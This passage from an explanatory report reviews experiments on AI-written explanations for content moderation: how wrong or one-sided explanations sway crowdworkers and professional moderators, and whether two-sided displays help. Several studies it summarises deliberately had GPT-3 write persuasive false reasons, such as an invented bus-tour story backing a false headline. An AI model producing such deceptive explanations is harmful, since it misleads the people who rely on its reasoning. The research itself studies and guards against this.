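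In the main set of experiments, people who saw the model's suggestions reported that they understood the task better and felt more confident in their answers. Their results on simple comprehension checks did not change significantly, but their labels moved towards those the model had suggested. A platform that evaluates explanations by asking moderators whether they find them useful could therefore conclude that the explanations help when they only influence the moderators' labels.

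### What a better model could add

GPT-3.5 is far behind the models available in 2026, so the BiasX result for model-written explanations may not apply to current models. No known study has repeated BiasX with a newer one. Newer models may misread fewer posts, as GPT-4 did in the researchers' small check. However, *SoftHateBench* (2026), a benchmark of hostile posts worded to comply with platform policies, found that moderation systems still fail to detect implicit hate.

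The experts misread no posts by the researchers' standard, so the group shown their explanations gives a rough idea of the most a model could achieve with the same format just by making fewer mistakes. Accuracy over the four actions would rise from 61.8% to about 66.5%, and people would still let through about a third of hard-toxic posts.

Explanations might work better if they included the reasoning that BiasX explanations leave out and cited the rule that the post breaks. A moderator could then check each step, including whether the rule covers the group in question, which the explanation of the Alabama joke did not address. BiasX did not test explanations of this kind.

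## What happens when the explanation is wrong

GPT-3.5's explanations implied the wrong verdict on only five of the 30 posts in BiasX, including the Alabama joke. For their 2023 survey, Wang and colleagues deliberately produced wrong explanations by having GPT-3 write two for each tweet, one arguing that it was hateful and one arguing that it was not, so one of the two always contradicted the tweet's label.

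### Two opposite arguments for every tweet

The 100 tweets came from HateXplain, a public dataset in which three annotators labelled each post. The tweets fell into four groups, according to how many of the annotators had called them hateful. Each tweet took the majority label, which was "hateful" for half of them.

Wang and colleagues recruited 2,400 US residents through Mechanical Turk and Clickworker and ran three rounds with different people in each. In the first, people saw only a tweet and rated how hateful it was from 1 to 5. In the second, they also read an argument for one verdict, either a short one or a step-by-step one written by GPT-3, and rated its quality. In the third, they saw either both arguments or a neutral description of the tweet's context.

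That makes eight displays. Three people rated each of the 100 tweets under each display, for a total of 2,400 ratings, so each person judged only one tweet and had no chance to learn how often the explanations were wrong.

### How far the ratings moved

These are the average hatefulness ratings:

| Explanation shown | Tweets labelled hateful | Tweets labelled not hateful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
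| None | 3.96 | 3.16 | 0.80 |
| Short: why it is hateful | 3.94 | 3.64 | 0.30 |
| Short: why it is not hateful | 3.57 | 2.73 | 0.84 |
| Step by step: why it is hateful | 4.39 | 3.25 | 1.14 |
| Step by step: why it is not hateful | 3.81 | 2.69 | 1.12 |
| Context only | 4.05 | 2.82 | 1.23 |

The short argument that a tweet was hateful raised the hatefulness ratings of tweets labelled not hateful by almost half a point. It did not change the ratings of tweets labelled hateful, perhaps because people already considered them hateful. The gap in ratings between the two groups therefore shrank from 0.80 to 0.30. Most explanations in a queue of flagged posts also argue that the post is toxic. If moderators reacted as these readers did, short explanations would make it harder for them to tell toxic posts from harmless ones.

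The result was worse when every short explanation was wrong. Readers rated the tweets labelled hateful at 3.57 and the others at 3.64, when the tweets labelled hateful should have scored higher.

Step-by-step arguments did much less damage, because they changed the average rating significantly only when they agreed with the label. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had to invent convoluted reasoning to excuse a hateful tweet, and that readers found it unsound. But readers rated these long excuses as sounder (2.88) than the short ones (2.35), so it is unclear why the short ones swayed them more.

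How persuasive readers found an explanation was also a poor guide to how much it influenced them. The short excuses for hateful tweets scored 2.33 out of 5 for persuasiveness, the lowest of all the one-sided arguments, yet they lowered the hatefulness ratings by 0.39. A platform can't rely on moderators to report which explanations have swayed them.

The context descriptions scored worst for quality but had the widest gap. One figure behind that gap is doubtful, because the paper reports a drop of 0.24 for tweets labelled not hateful, while its averages imply a drop of 0.34.

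### How many tweets people misjudged

Wang and colleagues also turned the ratings into labels. A rating of 1 or 2 counted as "not hateful", a rating of 4 or 5 counted as "hateful", and the majority of the three readers decided the tweet's label. They counted a tweet as misclassified if readers with an explanation gave it a different label from the readers in the first round.

Accusations tended to make readers label harmless tweets as hateful, and excuses tended to make them label hateful tweets as harmless. Even the neutral context descriptions led readers to label a substantial number of hateful tweets as harmless. The counts appear in a bar chart whose scale ends at 20 tweets, so the figure of roughly 20% describes the worst displays and is not an average.

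Some of these changes would have happened without any explanation, because different people judged the tweets in each round. Suppose each reader has an 80% chance of choosing the more common label for a tweet. The chance that a panel of three reaches that label is:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Two such panels would disagree on about 19% of tweets (2 × 0.896 × 0.104). The survey had no second group without explanations, so it could not measure the size of this effect. The average ratings are better evidence, because several moved towards the argument by more than chance would explain.

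### How a wrong reason misleads a reader

GPT-3 had both defended the "ban the nazis" tweet and accused it of playing down Nazi ideology, and readers' ratings of the tweet changed with the explanation they saw. The tweet doesn't show what its author had posted or why anyone objected. A reader without that background may have no firm interpretation, and the explanation supplies one. The quality of the writing also gave readers no clue that an accusation was wrong. Across the survey, short accusations against tweets labelled not hateful scored 3.91 for fluency, slightly more than those against tweets labelled hateful.

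Checking the accusation takes more work than accepting it. No phrase in the tweet describes Nazi ideology as harmless, but that doesn't refute the explanation, which is about what the tweet implies. The reader has to think of another interpretation and decide which is more likely, and the explanation was supposed to save that work. When an explanation wrongly describes a post as harmless, the reader may stop looking for a hidden meaning, as with the Alabama joke.

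#### Separating the reason from the verdict

Everyone in the survey who read an argument also learned which verdict it supported, so the verdict alone might have influenced them. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues separated the effect of the argument from that of the verdict in an experiment on factual claims (*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, 2024). They asked 1,192 people on Prolific to rate how likely each of 20 news headlines or trivia statements was to be true. After each rating, an AI system called the statement true or false, and participants could revise their answer. About half of the participants also saw a reason written by GPT-3, and about half of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

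Wrong verdicts strengthened belief in false headlines, and weakened belief in true ones, more when they came with reasons. These wrong explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", and GPT-3 supported it with details of a nationwide bus tour that would stop in Raleigh. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not necessarily protected. The researchers had selected the best of several explanations for each statement, so unselected explanations might have been less persuasive.

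Participants found a reason less credible when it wouldn't have supported the verdict even if it were true. That check is of limited use for subtle toxicity. For example, a model might flag "Lock your bikes, three went missing last week" as toxic and explain that the post calls newcomers thieves. That reason would support the verdict if it were true, so the moderator can only find the mistake by interpreting the post again.

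### Tasks in which the reader can check the reason

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets people verify the AI's answer. The paper's main example is a maze. It takes a while to find out whether a maze has a way through, but if the AI draws a path, anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. People can then accept the right answers quickly and spend their effort on the mazes that the AI got wrong.

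Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, including Carton and colleagues' test of highlights on toxic comments, people working with the AI did not beat both. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so without the explanation, when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations let people check the answer.

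Some explanations of toxicity are easy to check. If the explanation is that a post contains a slur, the moderator can look for the word. There is no such test for an implied insult. Hu and Lee use an automatic method that hides the words an explanation quotes, but they concede that judging whether a post really attacks a group remains subjective. Some explanations also depend on facts outside the post, such as whether three bicycles really went missing last week.

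#### What checking costs

People may not have time to check a reason, even when they are able to. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers on Prolific to each judge whether 20 claims were true. One group saw only the claims, another also saw passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw the claims with explanations by GPT-3.5, which gave the right answer for 78% of them.

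| Display | All claims | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

The explanations saved a minute and a half per claim, but people shown a wrong explanation did worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they apparently didn't notice which ones needed more thought. Some wrote that an explanation had convinced them because it quoted the passages, even when its quotation or reasoning was wrong.

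The net effect depends on how often the explanations are right. If a is that share, G the gain in accuracy from a right explanation and L the loss from a wrong one, then:

Net change = a × G − (1 − a) × L

Here G is 26 points and L is 14, so the explanations help overall if more than 35% of them are right. Across all posts, a detector would normally be right far more often than that. But among the cases that Bachar and colleagues' method passed to people, only about a third of the verdicts were right. With the same G and L, the benefit would disappear. Fact-checkers in doubt can also check Wikipedia, while a moderator often has only the post.

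### Explanations and AI advice in general

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations add anything when people already see the AI's verdict and confidence score. The 1,626 crowdworkers decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. After each answer, participants learned whether they were right, and they earned a bonus for accurate answers.

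On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's verdict and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw which words the verdict was based on reached 88%. The explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people with explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

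The book reviews were an exception, with explanations raising accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to distrust the AI after seeing obvious errors. Moderators see fewer obvious errors when toxicity is subtle, because the posts that mislead a detector can easily mislead a person too.

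The expert explanations that helped in BiasX were always right by that study's standard. When expert explanations defended whatever the AI recommended, right or wrong, they gave no significant benefit over the confidence score. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote the explanations, including a plausible argument for each wrong answer.

#### The meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which makes studies with different scales comparable.

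| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

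AI advice usually helped people, but on average people with AI advice did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation or a confidence score made no significant difference.

Two tasks from one of the studies illustrate the last two rows. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time. People correctly identified 81% of birds alone and 90% with the AI. They recognised only 55% of fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI achieved by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule advice.

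In moderation, either the AI or the person could be more accurate. In BiasX, GPT-3.5's implied verdicts were more accurate than the crowdworkers who read its explanations. A trained moderator reviewing the detector's least certain cases may well be more accurate than the detector, and the meta-analysis gives some reason to expect a benefit in that case.

The same team has since published a second analysis, limited to generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The team checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

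The finding on explanations changed. In the new analysis, studies in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). That could mean language models write more useful explanations than older systems did. But the team calls this analysis exploratory because studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. An explanation that made people follow the AI more often would also raise their accuracy wherever the AI was more accurate than they were, even if it didn't help them notice the AI's mistakes.

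### Would trained moderators be misled too?

The readers in Wang and colleagues' survey had a one-sentence definition of hate speech, no rulebook and no moderation experience. A professional moderator who knows the policy can check an explanation against it, and would learn over many posts how far to trust the explanations. *AutoAnalysis* found that crowdworkers benefit less from AI than other participants, so experiments with crowdworkers may understate the benefits of AI help. As far as is known, nobody has repeated the survey with professionals.

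GPT-3 was also instructed to argue for one side, and half of its one-sided arguments contradicted the label. A working classifier should be wrong less often than that. But whenever it flags something wrongly, a language model that has to explain the flag is likewise being instructed to defend a wrong decision.

The disputed labels also weaken the study. Readers without explanations gave the tweets labelled not hateful an average of 3.16, on the hateful side of the scale, so some of the accusations counted as wrong may have been reasonable. *Exploring the Potential and Perils of GPT-3 in Moderating Hate Speech* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, also describes the sample of 100 tweets as small.

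### Fewer errors, but perhaps more convincing ones

GPT-3 is long out of date, and no known study has repeated the survey with a newer model. But newer models still make mistakes when classifying hate speech. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), labels from gpt-5-mini, a 2025 model, differed from human labels on 13.6% of texts generated by language models. In 748 of these 1,066 cases, the model labelled the text hateful and people had labelled it not hateful.

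If that pattern holds for social media posts, most wrong explanations from such a model would be for harmless posts that it flagged. Readers in Wang and colleagues' study also found this kind of error more convincing. They rated short explanations for wrongly flagging a post about a point higher for persuasiveness than short explanations for wrongly clearing one. Liartis and colleagues note that the exaggeration in some of their system's explanations is consistent with how readily it flags content in general.

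How many bad decisions wrong explanations cause depends on how often they occur and how often moderators accept them. Suppose an old model is wrong about 20 posts in 100 and moderators accept 40% of its wrong explanations. They make 8 bad decisions. If a new model is wrong about only 10 posts in 100 but moderators accept 70% of its wrong explanations, they still make 7. The acceptance rate could rise because the new model writes better, or because moderators who rarely catch an error stop looking for one. Published tests of newer detectors report error rates but seldom measure how often people accept the errors.

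## Policy text and highlighted phrases shown to professional moderators

The Snapchat study by Calabrese and colleagues is the only known experiment to test explanations on professional moderators. Highlighted phrases made the moderators slightly faster, while the text of the rule made no difference to their speed. Neither display clearly changed their accuracy.

### One post on three screens

Each of the 25 moderators judged 2,400 English posts, 800 with each of three displays. For "immigrants are parasites", the displays would look like this:

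| Display | What the moderator would see |
|---|---|
| Post only | The post |
| Rule text (generic explanation) | The post and a rule against dehumanising speech about people with protected characteristics, such as comparing them to insects |
| Tags (structured explanation) | The post, with "immigrants" marked as target and protected characteristic, and "are parasites" marked as dehumanising comparison |

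"Immigrants" has two tags because it identifies both the target of the post and a trait that the rule protects. A post that lacks a necessary element, such as a protected group as its target, is not hate speech under this scheme. Another tag, "negative stance", marks words in which the author rejects a hateful statement they have quoted.

None of the moderators were new hires, and all had experience with abusive language and with text-only posts, although most of them usually review posts that combine text with other media. They got no training for the experiment, only one example of each display. The researchers told them to judge whether the post broke the policy, not whether the explanation was correct. The researchers also said that the platform was timing them.

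No moderator saw the same post twice. The researchers rotated three blocks of 800 posts among the displays so that an easier block couldn't favour one display. They also varied the order in which moderators used the displays.

### Explanations with planted errors

The explanations came from tags that human annotators had already added to PLEAD, the study's dataset, rather than from a detector. The best published model for generating such tags had an F1 score of about 53%. Calabrese and colleagues reasoned that if about half of the explanations were wrong, they could not measure how useful correct ones are.

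They still planted some errors, to keep the task realistic. Each block of 800 posts had this make-up:

| Posts | Number | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Break the policy | 640 | Correct |
| Break the policy | 80 | Wrong |
| Do not break the policy | 80 | Wrong |

To make a harmless post look like a violation, the researchers added a false tag or removed a "negative stance" tag. One post reads "Women like me are scum? Shut up". The correct tags mark "Shut up" as negative stance because the poster is rejecting the insult. The altered version omitted that tag, so the remaining tags suggested an attack on women.

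For posts that did break the policy, the researchers removed one correct tag and added a wrong one. In a post that calls Muslim countries "full of terrorists", for example, the altered tags marked the author's transgender boyfriend as the target. The researchers checked and edited the errors by hand because they feared obvious mistakes would lead moderators to ignore all the explanations.

### Seconds saved

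To estimate the effect on speed, the researchers fitted a model of this form to the times from the post-only display and one of the other two:

time = usual speed of this moderator + b × length of post + c × display

Here "display" is 0 for the post alone and 1 for the post with an explanation, so c is the number of seconds the explanation adds or saves. With the post alone, moderators' average times ranged from 6.58 seconds for the fastest to 45.03 for the slowest. The researchers left out unusually long times and the first 20 posts in each display, when moderators were still getting used to the screen.

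| Explanation | Change in time per post | p |
|---|---|---|
| Rule text | +0.02 ± 0.32 s | 0.94 |
| Tags | −1.34 ± 0.32 s | < 0.001 |

The moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average, so the tags saved 7.4% of their time. At that rate, a moderator working eight hours without a break would review about 1,710 posts instead of 1,590.

If the ± figures are standard errors, as they appear to be, the 95% interval for the tags runs from about 0.7 to 2.0 seconds saved, and any average effect of the rule text was probably smaller than 0.7 seconds in either direction. These estimates come from a model in which an explanation has the same effect on every moderator. The effect clearly varied, so the interval understates the uncertainty about the saving for another team.

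#### Who became faster

The researchers also tested each moderator separately against their own speed with the post alone:

| Explanation | Faster | No clear change | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule text | 5 | 13 | 7 |
| Tags | 9 | 13 | 3 |

With either explanation, 12 moderators changed speed significantly, when chance alone would have produced about one. This was true even of the rule text, which had no effect on average. The rule text may have helped some moderators and hindered others, but the order of the displays probably also affected their speed.

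Of the nine moderators who started the experiment with tags, two were faster with them, three were slower and four showed no clear change. Of the 16 who saw tags later, seven were faster and none were slower. Calabrese and colleagues suggest that everyone needed time at the start to adjust to unfamiliar material. In the survey afterwards, 48% of the moderators said the posts differed from their usual work in topic, slang and abbreviations.

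Practice is unlikely to explain the average saving, because each display came first for eight or nine moderators. Tags came first for nine, so practice would make their saving look slightly smaller. But the order makes individual results hard to interpret, because a moderator who sped up may have been helped by the tags, practice or both.

#### If a model wrote the tags

The 1.34-second saving is an average over correct and wrong tags, and the paper doesn't give separate times for the two. The saving with a less accurate generator would depend on how much a wrong tag slows moderators down.

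In the experiment, 80% of the posts had correct tags. If wrong tags didn't slow moderators down, each correct tag saved about 1.7 seconds, and a generator that was right half the time would save about 0.8 seconds per post. But if a wrong tag adds as much time as a correct one saves, the same generator would save no time.

The 53% figure is from 2022, and current language models may well tag more accurately. No known study has measured how quickly professional moderators work with model-generated tags.

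### Why accuracy hardly moved

Neither explanation significantly changed how often the moderators' decisions matched the answer key. But 90% of the posts broke the policy, so a moderator who answered "violation" every time would have scored 90%, close to the best moderator's 92% when shown only the post. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of how well moderators told harmful posts from harmless ones.

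The researchers also checked the 80 harmless posts separately. A moderator who relied only on the tags would have got all of them wrong, yet accuracy on these posts didn't change significantly either. This is the best available evidence that professionals don't automatically accept a wrong explanation. However, with about 2,000 decisions per display, the researchers could have missed a drop of two or three percentage points.

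The other 80 posts with wrong explanations do not test overreliance. These posts did break the policy, and their altered tags still indicated a violation, so a moderator who accepted the wrong reason would have reached the right decision.

The crowdworkers in the survey by Wang and colleagues were easier to sway with short written accusations. The difference may come from the moderators' experience, but tags are also easier to check than a written argument. For example, a moderator who reads to the end of "Women like me are scum? Shut up" can see that the tags leave out the important part.

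### Speed for experts, accuracy for novices

To judge a post, a moderator has to work out who it is about and what it claims about them, remember which rule might apply, and decide whether the context changes anything. A novice can fail at any of these steps. An experienced moderator mostly has to find the relevant words, and tags can shorten that search, but the rule text repeats what the moderator already knows.

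Three of the 25 moderators said they ignored the rule text, and 20 looked at it only when they were in doubt, which would explain why it didn't slow people down on average either. Extra material does slow professionals down when they feel obliged to check it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which some software engineers saw AI-written code changes while they reviewed a colleague's work. Their reviews took 5.5% longer, and engineers said they felt responsible for vetting the AI's changes too. When the team collapsed the changes so that reviewers had to open them, the slowdown disappeared.

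Crowdworkers who saw intent tags in the experiment by Carvallo and colleagues reached 79% accuracy, well above those without help, but they took longer per post. The contrast with Snapchat's moderators fits the idea that novices gain accuracy and experts gain speed, but it could also come from the design of the two experiments. The crowdworkers' tags could reveal the verdict, while the Snapchat tags couldn't because even the harmless posts had tags that implied a violation. Finding out how much expertise matters would require testing novices and professionals on the same posts with the same displays.

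### Why the study says little about subtle toxicity

Calabrese and colleagues don't report separate results for open and implied hate. Most of the time the tags saved may have been on openly hateful posts, with little saved on posts like the bicycle one, where the moderator still has to infer the accusation.

The study also scored moderators against crowdworkers' labels, so if tags helped a moderator notice an insult that the crowdworkers had missed, the study would have counted the improvement as an error.

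Recent evidence from a news site suggests that professional moderators and readers can disagree widely. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared how 863 registered users of a US publisher's comment section, its AI system and its professional moderators judged the same real comments, which contained material such as hate speech, threats of violence and personal attacks. The users would have published about two thirds of the comments. Their decisions were closer to the AI's than to the professionals', and disagreement was especially marked for hate speech.

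Unlike those users, PLEAD's annotators worked from a detailed codebook, so they probably disagreed less with professionals. The researchers also relabelled some posts to fit Snapchat's rules. For example, PLEAD counts only attacks on protected groups as hateful, while Snapchat forbids threats against anyone. Barnoy also warns against treating professionals as a neutral standard, because their decisions reflect their employer's policies and priorities.

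No moderator in the Snapchat study saw a written explanation. The moderators said that slang, unknown words or symbols, and missing cultural context make posts hard to judge in their regular work. A tag can show that an unfamiliar word refers to a group of people, but not what the word suggests about them. Calabrese and colleagues therefore propose, but did not test, adding free-text explanations to the tags for complex posts. They expect that this might improve accuracy but not speed.

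### Preferences and measured benefits

After the experiment, the moderators answered a short survey:

| Question | Rule text | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred this display | 8% | 84% |
| Used it consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Used it only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Ignored it | 12% | 8% |

The remaining 8% had no preference. Although 21 of the 25 moderators preferred the tags, only nine were measurably faster with them. Some people may like a display for reasons other than speed, such as feeling surer of a decision. Moderators criticised the errors in the tags, and some said they still had to read the whole post for context. They did not think redesigning the tags would make them faster.

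Rewording hateful text is one way to try to protect moderators from distress. Park et al. found that the benefits people perceived from rewording did not match its measured effect on their well-being. Rewording did not reduce accuracy, and people found slightly more of the hateful posts.

#### Four principles for a review screen

Most of the advice on how to design review screens rests on opinion. Meske and Bunde (2022), in *Design Principles for User Interfaces in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, set out four principles for software that helps moderators detect hate speech:

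| Principle | How the test screen applied it |
|---|---|
| Give high-quality advice | The detector's verdict, with its confidence as a percentage |
| Explain the advice | Highlights on the words that mattered most to the verdict |
| Show the context of the case | The author's history of hate speech, earlier actions against them and a list of open cases |
| Leave the decision to the moderator | Options to act on the post, contact its author or correct the verdict |

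Meske and Bunde developed the principles over three rounds of testing. In the first, 11 people from a university environment, with six months to six and a half years of experience as social media moderators, commented on a draft. One found a bar chart of influential words superfluous, and another complained that the highlight colours were too intrusive for long sessions. Meske and Bunde removed the chart. They also replaced a graphical "confidence barometer" with a percentage, after an interviewee complained that the screen did not state the result clearly.

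In the second round, the researchers recruited 190 people online, all with some moderation experience, to rate an improved version. Most found it useful and easy to use. The researchers asked in a questionnaire whether the screen "improves my performance in detecting hateful content", but did not check whether it did.

The third round compared a screen with highlighted words and one without. Two groups of 180 people looked at examples of hate speech and then gave ratings from 1 to 5:

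| Average rating | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Effort required | 3.56 | 2.51 |
| How informative the screen is | 3.25 | 3.89 |
| Understanding of the process | 3.61 | 3.92 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.39 | 3.94 |

The highlights made the work seem much easier. Each version had its own experiment and participants, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Meske and Bunde acknowledge that they did not assess how the design affects performance in a real workplace.

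More trust is an improvement only if the detector is accurate enough to justify it. The researchers trained this detector on about 3,200 comments. It classified 86% of the test comments correctly but missed 79 of the 219 hateful ones. (The article's text swaps the two kinds of error, but its performance table shows which is which.) The highlights raised trust in the screen by about half a point without making the detector more accurate.

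Meske and Bunde also asked 80 software developers about the principles, and 66 said they would use them in a suitable project. This shows that the principles are clear enough to build from, but not that the resulting screen helps moderators make better decisions. The other evidence on highlighted words is mixed. Carton and colleagues found that highlights made crowdworkers miss more toxic comments, whereas the Snapchat tags, which also name the role of each phrase, saved professionals time.

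#### A dashboard scored by agreement

Geleta, Eckelt and colleagues tested a dashboard based on an earlier design by Bunde in *Exploring Intensities of Hate Speech on Social Media* (2023). It highlighted influential words and showed similar posts. It also had a confidence barometer and a bar chart of words, the two features that Meske and Bunde had dropped after their interviews.

The 40 participants were volunteers, 34 of them students, who acted as moderators for posts in English or German. They saw suggested labels and could accept or change them. One group got labels from a person, another from the detector, and a third from a person who had revised the detector's labels. The fourth group saw the detector's labels in the dashboard. Participants did not know which group they were in.

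In German, the dashboard group agreed with the suggested labels most often, 76% of the time. In English, the group whose labels a person had revised agreed most often, also 76% of the time. Geleta and colleagues conclude from the German result that explanations improve moderators' decisions.

Participants' agreement with the labels doesn't show how often they were right, though, because the German detector was right on only 68% of its test posts. If it did equally well on the posts in the study, and each label said only "hate" or "no hate", participants could have been right on anywhere from 44% to 92% of posts. They would have accepted 76 of every 100 labels. At best, they accepted all 68 correct labels and 8 wrong ones, and rejected the other 24 wrong ones, so they were right on 92 posts. At worst, they accepted all 32 wrong labels and only 44 correct ones, so they were right on 44.

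The groups were also very small. The paper describes ten people per group in each language, which would require 80 participants, not 40. With so few people, the different results in English and German could easily be due to chance.

### Other research with working reviewers

No later experiment is known to have tested explanations with professional moderators. Studies of working moderators usually address other questions, and some have tiny samples. In *Hybrid moderation in the newsroom* (2023), four moderators chose good comments to feature on a Dutch news site and were shown no explanations. *AURA* (2024) reports interviews with 22 content workers, 16 of them moderators, about how automation helps or could help them, but does not measure their performance.

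Automation can save far more time than tags did. *Experiences with the Introduction of AI-based Tools for Moderation Automation* (2021) reports that new tools saved a working team 40% of its time on voice forums. The software did part of the team's work, so the saving doesn't show that moderators judged any item faster.

The closest recent evidence on how paid reviewers respond when an AI points out problems comes from advertising. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five employees reviewed 120 AI-generated video ads and saw the errors that AI "judges" had found. They accepted 75% of the findings about how the product looked. Only 46% of the judge's findings had matched people's labels when they labelled ads without seeing such findings.

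If that 46% also held in the review, at least 29 of every 100 findings were wrong and the employees accepted them anyway. According to the paper, it is unclear how much of this was misplaced trust, because nobody independently labelled the ads in that round. Some findings may have drawn attention to real faults that unaided reviewers overlook. The findings also made the reviewers' marking more similar. Without the AI's help, one reviewer had marked far fewer scenes than a colleague, but with it that reviewer marked 59%, close to the 64% that others marked on the same ads. Members of a moderation team that adopted such a tool would agree more often, even if they were agreeing on the AI's mistakes.

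## Showing arguments on both sides, or only what the reviewer is missing

A written reason normally defends one verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. Researchers have tried two ways around this. One is to show arguments for and against each possible decision. The other is to name only those features of a post that an earlier judgement seems to have missed. For the bicycle post, the displays might look like this:

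| Display | What the moderator would see |
|---|---|
| One verdict with a reason | "Toxic. The post implies that immigrants are thieves." |
| Arguments on both sides | "For removal: the only ground for the warning is where the family comes from. Against removal: the post accuses nobody, and looking after your bicycle is ordinary advice." |
| What is missing | "An earlier reviewer approved this post. It ties a warning about theft to a family's origin." |

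### Both arguments about the same tweet

In the 2023 survey that tested GPT-3's one-sided arguments on crowdworkers, Wang and colleagues also showed some readers the accusation and the defence side by side. These are the average hatefulness ratings, from 1 to 5:

| Explanation shown | Average length | Tweets labelled hateful | Tweets labelled not hateful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.96 | 3.16 | 0.80 |
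| Both short arguments | 75 words | 3.97 | 3.14 | 0.83 |
| Both step-by-step arguments | 173 words | 4.11 | 3.13 | 0.98 |

None of the ratings differs significantly from the rating without an explanation. The short accusation alone, however, had raised the ratings of tweets labelled not hateful by almost half a point. Wang and colleagues conclude that people who see both arguments are less likely to be persuaded by either, and they recommend showing both in moderation.

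The averages support that advice less strongly than they appear to, because opposite changes cancel out. If one reader moves from 3 to 5 and another from 3 to 1, the average stays at 3. The majority labels suggest that something like this happened, since a considerable number of tweets still got a different label from readers who saw both short arguments than from readers who saw no explanations. As with the one-sided arguments, some of those labels would have changed anyway.

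On average, people who read the two short arguments separated hateful tweets from harmless ones about as well as people who read only the tweet. The 75 words of explanation therefore protected readers from a one-sided argument but did not otherwise help them.

The step-by-step pair led to fewer changed labels. However, some of these explanations ran past the bottom of a phone screen, and 69 of the 300 readers never scrolled down. When the researchers left those 69 out, the number of changed labels fell further. They suspect that some readers saw only the accusation, which came first. But people who scroll to the end may be more careful readers, so reading the second argument may not be what lowered the number.

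### An experiment with people who report illegal posts

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that directly compared a two-sided display with a single recommendation. The participants were ordinary users filing reports, not moderators reviewing them. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report illegal content, and a report has to explain why the content is illegal. The researchers modelled their form on Facebook's form for Germany, which asks users to choose from more than 20 legal provisions.

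The two-sided display follows "evaluative AI", an idea the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023. The software presents evidence for and against several answers and leaves the choice to the person, instead of recommending one answer and justifying it.

The researchers recruited people in Germany through Prolific and kept 450, split into three groups of 150. Everyone went through a feed of 12 invented posts in English, 10 harmless and two illegal. For each illegal post, participants had to choose the provision it broke, give reasons and recommend an action. They earned a bonus for correct choices and good reasons.

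One group had no help. The second group's form highlighted one provision and gave a short reason for it. The third group's form highlighted nothing and let participants open arguments for and against the different provisions.

#### Three kinds of planted error

Each participant's two illegal posts were variants of the same case. For example, one post called foreigners parasites who should be driven out, and its twin called refugees an infestation. In the groups with AI help, the advice was right for one of the two posts and wrong for the other. The researchers planted three kinds of error, which would look like this for a post that breaks the law against incitement to hatred:

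| Error | Example of the wrong provision | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Public incitement to crime | Close in meaning, so the advice sounds plausible |
| Overbreadth | Defamation of religions | Related, but stretches the law too far |
| Out of scope | Forgery of data | Has nothing to do with the post |

When the AI was wrong, both displays pointed to the same wrong provision. In the two-sided display, the researchers gave that provision the strongest supporting arguments and played down the others, some of which had little more than placeholder text. The two-sided display therefore favoured the wrong answer, although it didn't select it.

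#### Fewer errors accepted, slightly slower decisions

| Result | One provision with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision chosen when the advice was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right provision chosen when the advice was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median decision time when the advice was right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

People with the two-sided display did 28 percentage points better when the advice was wrong, far more than chance would explain, and 4.7 points worse when it was right. The 4.7-point difference could be chance, but a separate test did not establish that the displays were equally good when the advice was right. The extra half minute is also uncertain. The main analysis gave p = 0.064, and a second test, which looked only for a slowdown, gave p = 0.0498.

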